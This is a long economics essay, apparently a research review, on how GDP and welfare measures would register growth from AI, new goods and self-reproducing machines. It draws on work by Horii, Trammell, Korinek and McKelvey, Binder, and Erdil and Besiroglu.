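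*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) develops this idea into a full model. Most theories of long-run growth produce a steady rate only if existing knowledge helps new research to exactly the right degree. Horii cites evidence that improving products at a constant rate has become harder in almost every industry. In the model, the population is constant and firms introduce a fixed number of new goods each year, yet real GDP can grow at a steady rate even though neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any one of them grows exponentially.

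This happens under three conditions. New goods must keep arriving, each good must get cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people must spend little on very old goods. Measured growth is then the average rate at which prices fall relative to incomes, weighted by spending shares. In the simplest version of the model, it equals

g = β(ψ − σ) / (1 − σ)

Here β is the rate at which productivity improves for the newest goods, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between goods. ψ, which is below 1, measures how much a good's past improvement helps its further improvement. The formula applies when σ is below ψ. In one of Horii's numerical examples, β is 4%, ψ is 0.9 and σ is 0.8, which gives growth of 2% a year.

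The formula does not include the number of new goods per year. When Horii simulates a permanent 10% rise in research productivity, 10% more new goods eventually arrive each year, but GDP growth rises only temporarily because output soon grows in proportion to what the new goods add. In this model, an AI that permanently doubled the flow of inventions would raise long-run growth only if it also made each good improve faster. Horii notes that this result depends on his simple assumptions and would change if more research also sped up the improvement of existing goods.

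Horii finds that welfare grows faster than measured GDP, because GDP leaves out part of the value of the first units of a new good. Over a long enough period, the equivalent variation becomes infinite, because no income could buy today's well-being with only the goods of the distant past. With parameter values that give 2% growth, this takes less than 200 years.

### The rise and fall of spending on a good

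Trammell's 2026 model and Horii's both require people to spend less on goods as those goods become old and cheap. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen 2019) finds this kind of pattern in two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. For a century or more, manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity because people bought so much more as prices fell. Later, people had nearly all they wanted, and further gains in productivity reduced the number of jobs.

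VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, a summary of the research, attributes the change to the different uses people have for a good. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. As it gets cheaper, people buy it for many more uses, and purchases rise by a larger percentage than the price falls. Eventually few new uses are left, and purchases rise by a smaller percentage than the price falls. Spending on cloth therefore rises at first and then falls.

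Bessen's evidence covers three industries and mainly concerns jobs, so it supports the pattern in spending only indirectly. It also does not show whether the goods that replace cloth and steel in people's budgets grow faster or slower than cloth and steel once did.

### Whether this is Baumol's effect

In a comment on the 2025 example, the physicist Jess Riedel argued that it was still basically Baumol's effect and that the result came from the utility function, with little to do with automation or new products. To show this, Riedel kept the same utility function but made both goods available from the start, with productivity growing faster in the first. People buy only the first good until they have so much of it that the second is better value. Spending then shifts to the second good, and GDP growth falls from the fast rate towards the slow one, even though neither good's productivity growth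 has slowed. If automation doubled both rates of productivity growth, GDP growth could still end up lower than it was before the shift.

Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the future, because there is little reason to expect people's tastes to shift towards slow-growing goods just as AI arrives. Growth depends on whether everything people want has a limit, and Riedel expects GDP to grow rapidly if enough people want things that have no limit, such as planet-sized computers or the exploration of other galaxies.

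Trammell was happy to call this a Baumol effect, but his version does not require that there be anything only humans can make. People who apply Baumol's argument to AI usually point to something of that kind, and others reply that such things are hard to find. Trammell agreed that GDP growth would rise a lot if machines only moved the economy faster along its existing path. But he thought that a technology able to automate everything would probably also lead to goods that people would never otherwise have produced. The same technology would then cause both the automation and the shift in spending.

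Riedel doubted that many products would require full automation and could think only of contrived ones, such as human paintings of a fully automated economy. Trammell then added "new goods" to the title of his post and said he was arguing only that the effect was possible. He said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost to growth from automation, and noted that they could just as easily add to it.

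Riedel is right that growth slows in the example of food and quartets because extra food loses its value. It would slow in the same way if quartets had always existed but had been too expensive to buy. The size of the effect remains open because it depends on how quickly people get more of the goods they turn to.

### How fast new goods grow

Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might mean slower growth in each. One is that researchers have to divide their time among more goods. Suppose a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by 5% a year if they all worked on one good. If they divide their time equally among n goods, and a discovery about one good doesn't help with the others, productivity in each grows by 5/n% a year. An economy that invents more goods is then better off but has slower GDP growth. Some established growth models use the same mechanism to explain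 why growth hasn't sped up even though the number of researchers has risen so much.

The other reason is that producers often learn by making things. They make only small quantities of a new good while it is expensive, so their productivity may grow more slowly than it would for an established good. This seems the weaker reason, because a good that few people buy has little weight in GDP. Its slow productivity growth has little effect on average growth unless it continues once the good takes a large share of spending.

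AI would also increase research, which works against the first reason. If research effort rose 100-fold and the number of goods tenfold, each good would get ten times as much research, and growth in the example would rise from 5% to 50%. Growth would fall only if the number of goods rose more than 100-fold. Trammell's argument therefore requires AI to expand the range of goods faster than it expands research.

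Horii instead assumes that the newest goods improve fastest, and in his model GDP growth would eventually fade if firms stopped introducing new goods. Computers fit his assumption better than Trammell's, since their output was still growing very quickly in the late 1990s, decades after their invention. The arts and personal services are closer to Trammell's examples, though most of these arts and services are old.

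To find out which pattern is more common, researchers would need each product's quality-adjusted quantity and share of spending for every year since its introduction. Many new inventions should raise measured growth if product quantities grow faster than average during the years when people spend most on them, and lower it if they grow more slowly. In the second case, GDP would be a poor guide to how much people gain from AI. Three industries and a few well-known electronic products are too small a sample to settle this, and products not yet invented may behave differently.

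### Measuring lifetime utility

Trammell and Jones propose measuring well-being by how much people would pay to stay alive. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 a year to reduce their risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life (VSL).

A person who dies loses the well-being she would have had over the rest of her life, which Trammell and Jones call lifetime utility, W. Dividing it by m, the well-being she gets from one more dollar of spending, converts it into money:

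VSL = W / m

Lifetime utility therefore grows at the growth rate of the VSL plus the growth rate of m. Nobody can observe m, but saving gives an indication of how it changes. If people can earn an interest rate i and discount future well-being at a rate ρ, they save until a dollar spent today is worth as much to them as the dollar plus interest spent next year. For that to hold, m must grow at the rate ρ − i. The growth of lifetime utility is then

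g_W = g_VSL + ρ − i

The formula uses ordinary dollars, so it needs no price index. It also covers new goods, better medicine, cleaner air and political freedom, as long as these make people value their lives more. It assumes that people judge small risks of death correctly, that their expectations are right on average, and that they can buy annuities at a fair price.

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, Trammell and Jones put VSL growth at 6.0% a year, ρ at 1% and the interest rate at 4.7%. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility grew about fivefold. The usual method, which assumes a fixed relationship between real consumption and well-being in which each extra dollar is worth less than the last, gives roughly a doubling. Trammell and Jones think new goods can explain the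 difference by raising the limit on how well off a person can be.

The results for shorter periods are harder to believe. Lifetime utility grew by 10.1% a year in the 1940s, 1.1% in the 1950s, 7.4% in the 1960s and 3.0% in the 1970s, then fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024. That fall would mean that Americans had about a fifth less lifetime utility to look forward to in 2024 than in 1980. A change of data source may explain the fall. The estimates for 1940–80 come from the extra pay that men aged 18 to 30 received for dangerous work, while the 2024 figure is the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation uses for people of all ages. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, worries that not much can be learned from combining the two. But the earlier estimates alone show that lifetime utility more than tripled between 1950 and 1980. This excludes the 1940s, whose growth rate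 would be distorted if young men in 1940 expected to die in the war.

The choice of interest rate matters even more. With the VSL rising in proportion to income, Trammell and Jones get:

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 as a multiple of 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Trammell and Jones prefer the Treasury bill rate plus one percentage point. They add the point because investors accept a lower return on bills in exchange for their convenience. But the right rate is the one at which ordinary people weigh spending now against spending later, and nobody knows it to within a point. Allowing for financial risk could make the growth of lifetime utility negative, a problem they were still working on in March 2026. Other changes raise the estimate. For example, assuming there are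 no fair annuities raises the gain from fivefold to almost 13-fold.

Factors other than a large gain could also explain the data. Trammell suggests that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as a loss of belief in heaven, or more aware of dangers at work. They may also have saved for disasters that never came, in which case m fell faster than interest rates imply. He doubts that any one of these explains the whole gap and treats the result as modest evidence for each.

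The choice of interest rate would matter less if AI brought a sudden, large improvement in people's lives. An error of one percentage point changes the result by a factor of 2.3 over 84 years, but by only about 10% over ten years. Errors in the VSL would be a bigger problem over such a short period. The estimates imply that lifetime utility rose 2.7-fold in the 1940s and only 12% in the 1950s, so even a doubling within a decade would be hard to tell apart from noise.

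## The AI sector in today's GDP

AI services are themselves new goods, and the price of a given level of AI performance is falling even faster than the price of computation did in the decades when it fell fastest. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), estimates that AI computing created $251 billion of value in the United States in 2025. It also estimates that this "AI GDP" grew by 2,600% in real terms in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. Their shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, gives the rounded figures of $250 billion and 2,600% a year that newsletters such as Import AI quote. Korinek also works at the AI company Anthropic's institute, but did this research as an academic and think-tank fellow.

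### From electricity to AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey estimate how many hours chips ran from projections of data centres' electricity use, the power each type of chip draws, and each type's share of the installed stock. They then multiply those hours by the lowest contract price for renting each type, treating companies that run their own chips as if they had rented them. This puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing power grew faster than spending, slightly more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

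Hardly any data show how the chips were used, so the paper assumes that half the computing went into developing models and half into running them for users (inference). It then treats the AI sector as an island that trades with the human economy. The island produces trained models, which count as investment, and AI services, which the paper values at 1.5 times the cost of the computing. From the value of this output, the paper subtracts the cost of the electricity and labour the island imports.

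| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity and labour | 4.2 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The $250 billion of AI GDP overlaps with official GDP but is not entirely part of it. Computing accounts for only $219 billion, and that figure includes free services and companies' use of their own chips. Conversable Economist nevertheless describes the $250 billion as market spending on computing power, and so clearly part of GDP.

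To measure real growth in AI services, the paper uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. It tracks the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance each month. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer fell by less, about 94% a year, or 16-fold. Spending on services rose almost 2.5-fold, so their real output rose about 39-fold. For model development, the paper relies on research showing that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. This implies that the real output of model development grew almost ninefold.

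The changes are so large that the choice of index matters even within the AI sector. Besides AI GDP, the paper reports that quality-adjusted AI production grew by 2,290% in 2024. This figure is the simple average of 3,798% growth in services and 782% growth in model development. A Fisher index with the same equal shares would give 1,754%.

Late-year prices can make early AI GDP negative. At 2025 prices, everything the AI sector produced in 2023 would be worth roughly $2.4 billion, less than the $4.2 billion of electricity and labour that went into it. AI GDP in 2023 would then be below zero, and a growth rate calculated from it would be meaningless. The paper avoids this by chaining annual Fisher indices, but its dollar results still look odd. In 2023 dollars, AI GDP was $31.2 trillion in 2025, more than the nominal GDP of the United States. Like the chained-dollar figure for computation,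 this figure measures only how fast the quantity grew, which was 744-fold in two years.

### The same growth on five indices

AI GDP was about 0.83% of American GDP in 2025, if GDP was a little over $30 trillion, and about 0.35% in 2024. As an illustration, suppose all of it were final output, its quantity rose 27.6-fold in a year (the paper's figure for 2025), and the quantity of everything else stayed the same. Real GDP would then grow by:

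| Index | AI's share stays at 0.83% | AI's share rises from 0.35% to 0.83% |
|---|---|---|
| First-year prices (Laspeyres) | 22% | 9.3% |
| Second-year prices (Paasche) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Annual Fisher | 11% | 5.0% |
| Annual Törnqvist | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Quarterly chained Fisher | 3.1% | 2.0% |

These figures show how poorly a single annual step measures such a change. They are not estimates of American growth, since most AI output is not final and other output also changed. When the share is constant, the Törnqvist index exactly equals the result of chaining with infinitely short steps, 2.8%. The annual Fisher index gives almost four times as much, for the same reason that the direct Fisher index overstated growth in the economy of computation and care. Using quarterly links removes most of the excess.

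The Fisher and Törnqvist indices differ by eight percentage points here because of a sector with less than 1% of spending. An agency that adopted the paper's price index for AI would need to link its GDP figures more often than once a year, because otherwise the formula could add more to measured growth than AI did.

### Why official GDP shows less

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvement had passed directly into final output, it would have added two percentage points to American growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound. Official GDP shows a much smaller effect, partly because of who buys AI.

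Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 on AI and sells $100,000 of advice. GDP leaves out the $1,000 because the AI is an input, like the flour a baker buys. Suppose the same $1,000 then buys AI that is 27 times as capable. A better price index would raise the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount, so the two changes would cancel out. Real GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better advice, or frees people to produce something else, and statisticians record the gain. Correcting the price of AI directly changes real GDP only where AI is a final product, such as a household's subscription, an export or a model that counts as investment.

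Statistical agencies can't easily measure the rest. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out that agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy. Surveys combine these purchases with other software, or ask whether a firm uses AI but not how much. Some AI also arrives inside products that firms already have, such as office software. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the arrival of steam engines, when tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that connected them. The *System of National Accounts 2025* makes AI a distinct type of software, which should help agencies measure investment in it, but they still have to work out how to value AI and adjust for changes in its price.

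Free services show up even less in household spending. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025 of 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. The Bank of Canada paper partly avoids this gap by measuring computing rather than sales, so it includes the computing used to serve people who pay nothing.

Official deflators are another reason. According to Korinek and McKelvey, agencies treat quality-adjusted price falls of 20–30% a year as outliers even in fast-moving technology, far short of 94%. Software prices already make a visible difference to GDP. The official estimate of annualized American growth in the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.4% in the first release to 4.3% in the second. Wolfers's *Everyone Needs to Calm Down About the GDP Situation* attributes nearly a third of that revision to new data showing lower software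 prices. Businesses had therefore bought more software for the same money. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) fits this account, since the revision raised nominal GDP growth by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for real GDP.

Finally, much of the money spent on AI buys foreign equipment. When an American company installs $1 million of imported servers, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. BEA subtracts imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. This is correct because the servers were made abroad, but it means that even a huge building programme can have a small immediate effect on GDP. Its later effect depends on what the servers produce.

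### Output and value

Conversable Economist objects that quality adjustment measures what producers make and doesn't directly measure what buyers think it is worth. Extra speed and power may be very useful up to a point and add little after that, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% rise in value.

That is right about the AI sector's growth rate, but GDP calculations already account for some of it. If people spend the same share of their money on AI while its quantity rises 27.6-fold, one more unit must be worth about a 27th as much to them as before. The chained index therefore turns 2,658% growth in AI into 2.8% growth for the whole economy.

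The remaining objection is that the price index follows the cheapest model with a given benchmark score, and two models with the same score may not be equally useful. A bank that has tested one model thoroughly gains nothing from a cheaper one until it trusts the cheaper one enough to switch. If AI output really grew 9.2-fold instead of 27.6-fold because of such differences, its contribution to GDP would drop from 22% to 6.8% at first-year prices, but only from 2.8% to 1.9% with chaining over infinitely short steps. Chained GDP is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the quality adjustment than the growth of AI GDP is.

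Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use needlessly powerful models for simple tasks. They think growth would still be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement. They accept earlier findings that mismeasurement of the internet and other digital technology was too small to explain slow productivity growth, and they don't claim that AI materially distorts headline GDP today. They offer AI GDP as a supplement that shows how fast productive capacity is growing before it affects the rest of the economy.

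They argue for building it now because AI could become a substitute for workers. Better semiconductors still needed people to use them, which limited their effect on output. If AI can do a job by itself, buyers will compare its price with a worker's wage instead of with the price of last year's model. The price of AI might then fall more slowly, and growth in its capacity would add more directly to GDP. This is plausible, but competition between AI companies could still push prices well below the wage. The 2025 estimates can't show which would happen, because they come from a period when AI mostly helped people with their work.

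### AI investment and recent growth

So far AI is most visible in investment. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Investment in information-processing equipment grew by 37.4%, software by 9.6% and research and development by 7.5%. The second estimate revised growth in total equipment spending up to 21.8%, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) says the upgrades to business investment were mostly due to AI.

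These rates don't measure AI's contribution to GDP. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts the revised growth of business investment at 16.1%. Business investment is about a seventh of American GDP, so that would add about 2.3 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. But the report also says that imports subtracted about 2.6 points, which it links to the processors, memory chips and servers that data centres buy from abroad. Some of the investment and some of the imports had nothing to do with AI, so AI's net contribution could be anything from slightly negative to more than a point. In the second quarter, when GDP grew by 2.2%, all investment added about 0.8 points and the information industry about 0.5, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). Those two figures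 overlap, because one divides GDP by type of spending and the other by industry, and both include much besides AI.

Growth has also been uneven. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Growth in the next three quarters was 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%, so the economy grew by about 2.3% over the year, less than its average of 3% since 1960. One fast quarter is weak evidence of an acceleration, especially as the figures are still being revised. Platypus Economics' *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two* counts 32 revisions in the previous 239 quarters that were as large as the latest one.

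## Measured growth when machines build machines

So far, AI has added to GDP mainly through investment in servers and data centres that people design, build and install. After full automation, machines could build the next machines by themselves, and the output of investment goods could grow as fast as the machines reproduce. GDP would count much of that growth because a robot that a factory buys is investment, which is part of final output, unlike the AI services that a law firm buys as an input.

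### Growth in a stock of self-reproducing machines

Suppose K robots produce everything, including more robots, and each makes A robots' worth of goods a year. Total output is then AK. If people reinvest a share s of output and consume the rest, they add sAK robots a year to the existing K, so the number of robots grows at the rate

g = sA

Output is proportional to the number of robots, so it grows at the same rate. If a fraction d of the robots wears out each year, growth is sA − d. For example, if a robot can make one copy of itself a year, people reinvest 40% of output, and 10% of robots wear out each year, output grows by 30% a year.

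This growth can continue without new inventions. Today, extra machines add less and less to output because there are no extra workers to run them, but in this model the machines do the workers' jobs too. If inventions also raise A, growth speeds up. With the same s and d, it would be 70% a year once each robot could make two copies, and 110% once it could make three. Robots and consumer goods grow at the same rate, so every index gives the same figure.

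People might choose to save less as they got richer. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that this would not normally stop the acceleration, because the interest rate rises with A and makes saving more rewarding. If people weigh consumption now against consumption later, and robots don't wear out, consumption grows at the rate

(A − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount future well-being, and η is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If A is 100% a year, ρ is 2% a year and η is 2, consumption grows 49% a year. As long as η stays constant, a higher A means faster growth.

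But η may rise as people get richer. Trammell's model of new goods uses the utility function 1 − e^(−c) for each good. With that function, consumption in an economy with only one good and a constant A would rise by the same amount every year. Its percentage growth would fall toward zero, because people would have less and less reason to postpone consumption.

### How fast machines could reproduce

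Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock and would earn back its price in six weeks. The whole economy would take longer than that to reproduce itself, because robots also need factories, power stations and steel.

Binder therefore estimates reproduction from input–output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other. If x is the list of industries' outputs, the fastest rate g at which they can all expand together solves

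x = Mx + Dx + gBx

M gives the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the equipment and buildings it has to replace, and B the equipment and buildings it needs in total. The last term is what remains for expansion. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts with free labour and then adds other costs and delays. These are its results for factories that run day and night with realistic downtime, converted to annual growth:

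| Assumption added | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 134% | 10 months |
| Robots and computing have to be paid for | 120% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy cost more | 101% | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months to come into use | 80% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 26 months |

If factories ran only as much as they do now, the last figure would be 26%. Growth of more than 30% therefore depends on running factories harder, consuming less or improving production methods. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it uses American methods from 2017, which firms designed around human workers, and assumes no improvement in them. It also describes an economy that has already shifted towards heavy industry, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of today's 1%.

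Some parts of that economy may be harder to expand than the tables imply. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chip factories could be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips require only a small part of the economy's capital, but had not studied them separately from their larger sector. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, a robot component, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

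Better technology could eventually let machines reproduce much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers it plausible that the number of robots could double within months even if robots paid for all their own growth. For comparison, it notes that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours and that one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes. Trammell points out that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, doubling about every three weeks. According to Trammell, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that superintelligent robots directed to reproduce ever faster would probably reach roughly this rate before natural resources ran short.

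These comparisons show that physics allows complex things to reproduce quickly when they have enough food. They are weak evidence of how soon anyone could build a robot that does so, and an octopus egg still has to grow into an adult. Binder's estimates are a better guide to the first years after full automation because they start from existing factories.

### The first years of growth

Even if automated factories doubled every 14 months, GDP growth would not jump to 80% at once. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an automated sector that starts from nothing, reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share, f, of the old economy's output. If prices don't change and each dollar of the sector's capital produces g dollars of output a year, net of wear, reinvestment alone makes the sector grow at a continuous rate g. With the added share, its output matches the old economy's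 after ln(1 + 1/f)/g years.

With f = 5% and Binder's rate after delays (g = 0.59), this takes 5.2 years:

| Years since the start | Automated sector's share of output | Growth of total output, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 32% | 23% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% |
| 8 | 85% | 66% |

The old economy doesn't grow in this example. Measured growth starts slowly because the automated sector is small, and it accelerates because that sector's share rises. In the economy of computation and care, growth faded because the fast sector's share fell. Binder's own simulations also show a delay of several years. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

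### Investment's weight in GDP

The table assumes that machines keep their price. In practice, goods that machines make in huge numbers would probably become much cheaper, which could reduce their weight. If s is now investment's share of GDP, and g_C and g_I are the growth rates of consumption and investment, measured growth is

g = (1 − s)g_C + s × g_I

Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, so suppose investment's share, s, is 20%. If machine production doubles every year and consumption grows by 2%, the continuous rates are 69.3% and 2.0%. Their weighted average is 15.4%, which compounds to about 17% a year. For real GDP to grow by 30% a year, investment's share would have to be about 36%.

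| Investment's share of GDP | Machine output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 34% | 17% | 9% |
| 36% | 67% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 102% | 43% | 20% |

Measured growth of 17% is far below the growth in machines, but it would still be almost six times the American average since 1960, and it would continue for as long as investment's share held steady. If machine output doubles while consumption grows by 2%, that share stays the same when the price of machines falls by 49% relative to consumer goods. It rises if the price falls by less and shrinks if the price falls by more.

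Durán and Licandro use a model in which the share does hold. Part of the stock of machines, h, makes consumer goods, and the rest makes more machines:

consumption = h^α

new machines = A(k − h)

Here k is the total number of machines, A is net of wear, and α is below 1. If α is about 0.03, doubling the number of machines raises consumption by only 2%. Each additional machine adds less to consumption than the last, so the price of machines falls, and in this model it falls at exactly the rate that keeps investment's share constant. If η is 1, the share, after subtracting wear, is

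s = g_C / (g_C + ρ)

If consumption grows by 2% a year and ρ is 8%, investment takes 20% of net output. If ρ is 2% instead, investment takes half of net output, and measured growth is about 43%. People patient enough to invest half of their income also place a high value today on future machines.

Investment's share would not hold steady if there were a limit to how much machines could add to consumption. Suppose even an infinite number of machines could only double the output of consumer goods, because production also needed human workers. Each new machine would eventually add so little that the price of machines fell faster than their number rose. Investment's share would then shrink towards zero, and measured growth would fade even while the number of machines kept doubling. This is because GDP counts machines as final goods but values them at prices that depend on what people expect to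 get from them.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar doubt, asking who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that governments might want ever more machines for an arms race or for projects to remake the world, even if consumers didn't want more goods. GDP would count those purchases too. Investment could remain a large share of spending without benefiting households much. Whether it does depends on what governments and owners of machines decide, which the sA model can't predict.

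### What could lower measured growth

Investment includes houses, offices and software as well as machines. If only half of investment doubles each year and everything else grows by 2%, measured growth is 9% instead of 17%. After full automation, robots could build houses too, so this difference would matter mostly in the early years.

Poor deflators would have a larger effect here than they had for lighting or computers, because investment makes up a fifth of spending. Suppose the price of machines of a given quality falls by 49% a year relative to consumer goods, but the official index shows a fall of only 25%. Machine output then appears to grow by 36% instead of 100%, and measured GDP growth is 8% instead of 17%. This error is more likely if each new model of robot can do twice as much than if factories make twice as many robots of the same model.

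Depreciation, d, directly reduces the rate at which machines can multiply, sA − d. GDP, unlike net domestic product, does not subtract the cost of replacing what wears out. If machines double every year and gross investment is 20% of GDP, GDP grows by 17% whatever the rate of wear. But net product grows by 15% if a tenth of the machines wears out each year, and by only 10% if half of them do. GDP could therefore overstate how productive a short-lived generation of machines was.

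Measuring net product in units of consumption gives a far lower growth rate. This measure divides the money value of net investment by the price of consumer goods instead of the price of machines. In the example where machine output doubles and investment's share stays constant, net investment measured this way grows only as fast as consumption, so growth is 2% a year instead of 17%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1976 that, under certain conditions, net product in units of consumption equals the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much as the economy's whole future consumption.

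Durán and Licandro object to measuring output in units of consumption, because people today also value investment for the consumption it makes possible later. They treat a household as if it had preferences over today's consumption and today's net investment, and calculate the equivalent variation from those preferences. For very small steps, the result is exactly the share-weighted growth rate. This also holds when households differ, if each is weighted by its income.

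That is a good reason to include investment, and the resulting 17% is a reasonable measure of growth in production, but 2% is a better measure of the improvement in people's lives. In the example, consumption grows by 2% every year forever, so moving one year ahead would make a person exactly as well off as adding 2% to all her present and future consumption. The 17% figure is higher because the additional machines are valued at today's prices, although each will be worth only half as much a year later.

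### The 30% threshold

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, the 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, counts growth as explosive only if world output in a year exceeds its highest previous level by at least 30%, so a rapid recovery from a crash doesn't count. They took the threshold from earlier work by Davidson. It is about ten times the growth rate of advanced economies today, and no theory implies that anything special happens at that point. Growth of 17% therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence against full automation just because it is below 30%.

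One of their arguments is close to the sA model. AI workers and ordinary capital both grow through investment, and technology doesn't improve. If labour accounts for 70% of output, growth exceeds 30% a year when the cost of an AI worker is at most

s^(10/7) × $150,000

One calculation puts the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, or about 40% if AI workers and capital wore out at 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output. That higher cost becomes less of an obstacle as the price of computing falls. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

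Erdil and Besiroglu also consider tasks that people will always want humans to do. If these make up a quarter of the economy and σ is 1/3, output can still rise eightfold. Annual growth would exceed 30% if that rise happened within about eight years. They think a tenth or less of tasks and a σ of 0.7 are more realistic, which would allow output to rise a thousandfold or more. These calculations assume CES preferences, so they leave out cases where people spend a growing share of their income on slow-growing goods as they get richer.

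They think measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth, partly because later revisions of GDP in the United States and other large economies have not been systematically upward or downward. Counting free digital content would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They add that uncertainty about errors should widen forecasts in both directions.

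The evidence from revisions is weaker than it looks because revisions compare early estimates with later ones that use better data, and both can miss the same quality improvement. The error in the machine deflator, which halved measured growth, could come from such an improvement. But even 8% growth would be hard to miss, so Erdil and Besiroglu are probably right that faulty statistics would not make a machine boom look like ordinary growth.

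If AI that can do most or all tasks arrives, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Their doubts are mainly about regulation, the pace of automation, and inputs such as land and energy that can't grow as quickly as machines.

### Goods in fixed supply

Land and other natural resources would eventually limit machine production, but perhaps not soon. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If land keeps a constant 5% share of income and machines can do all the work, the economy's steady growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology that improves by 1% a year then produces 20% growth, compared with about 1.5% when capital receives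 a third of income and labour is fixed. Growth of 30% would require technology to improve by 1.5% a year. If land were harder to replace than a constant share implies, its share would rise towards one and growth would slow.

Other goods in fixed supply could slow measured growth without limiting what machines can produce. Trammell mentions natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, and the human touch. If such goods took 90% of spending and the output of everything else doubled each year, measured growth would be about 7%. If a government banned the sale of the fixed goods, they would drop out of GDP and measured growth would rise to 100%, though people would be worse off and the machines would produce no more than before.

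Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, he takes the octopus comparison as a natural central case, which would put peak growth at one million or ten million times today's rate. But he thinks growth could be much slower, partly because the range of goods may expand as his new-goods models describe. If no fixed-supply good holds GDP back that early, his middle 50% of outcomes runs from 10 times to a trillion times today's growth rate.

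Together these estimates imply an even chance that growth peaks at no more than about ten times its current rate, since 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. With current growth at about 3%, that peak would be about 30%, which is roughly the threshold Erdil and Besiroglu use, and they also give even odds. But the two forecasts are only loosely comparable, because Trammell sets no deadline and much of his doubt comes from what people will buy, while Erdil and Besiroglu mostly doubt how quickly automation and production can expand.

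Trammell's range is also less extreme when expressed in doubling times. If current growth is 3% a year, growing ten times as fast would double output in about 2.6 years. Growing a trillion times as fast, measured over a full year, would double it about every ten days. The doubling times therefore differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, which is wide but not unreasonable given that nobody has built these machines.

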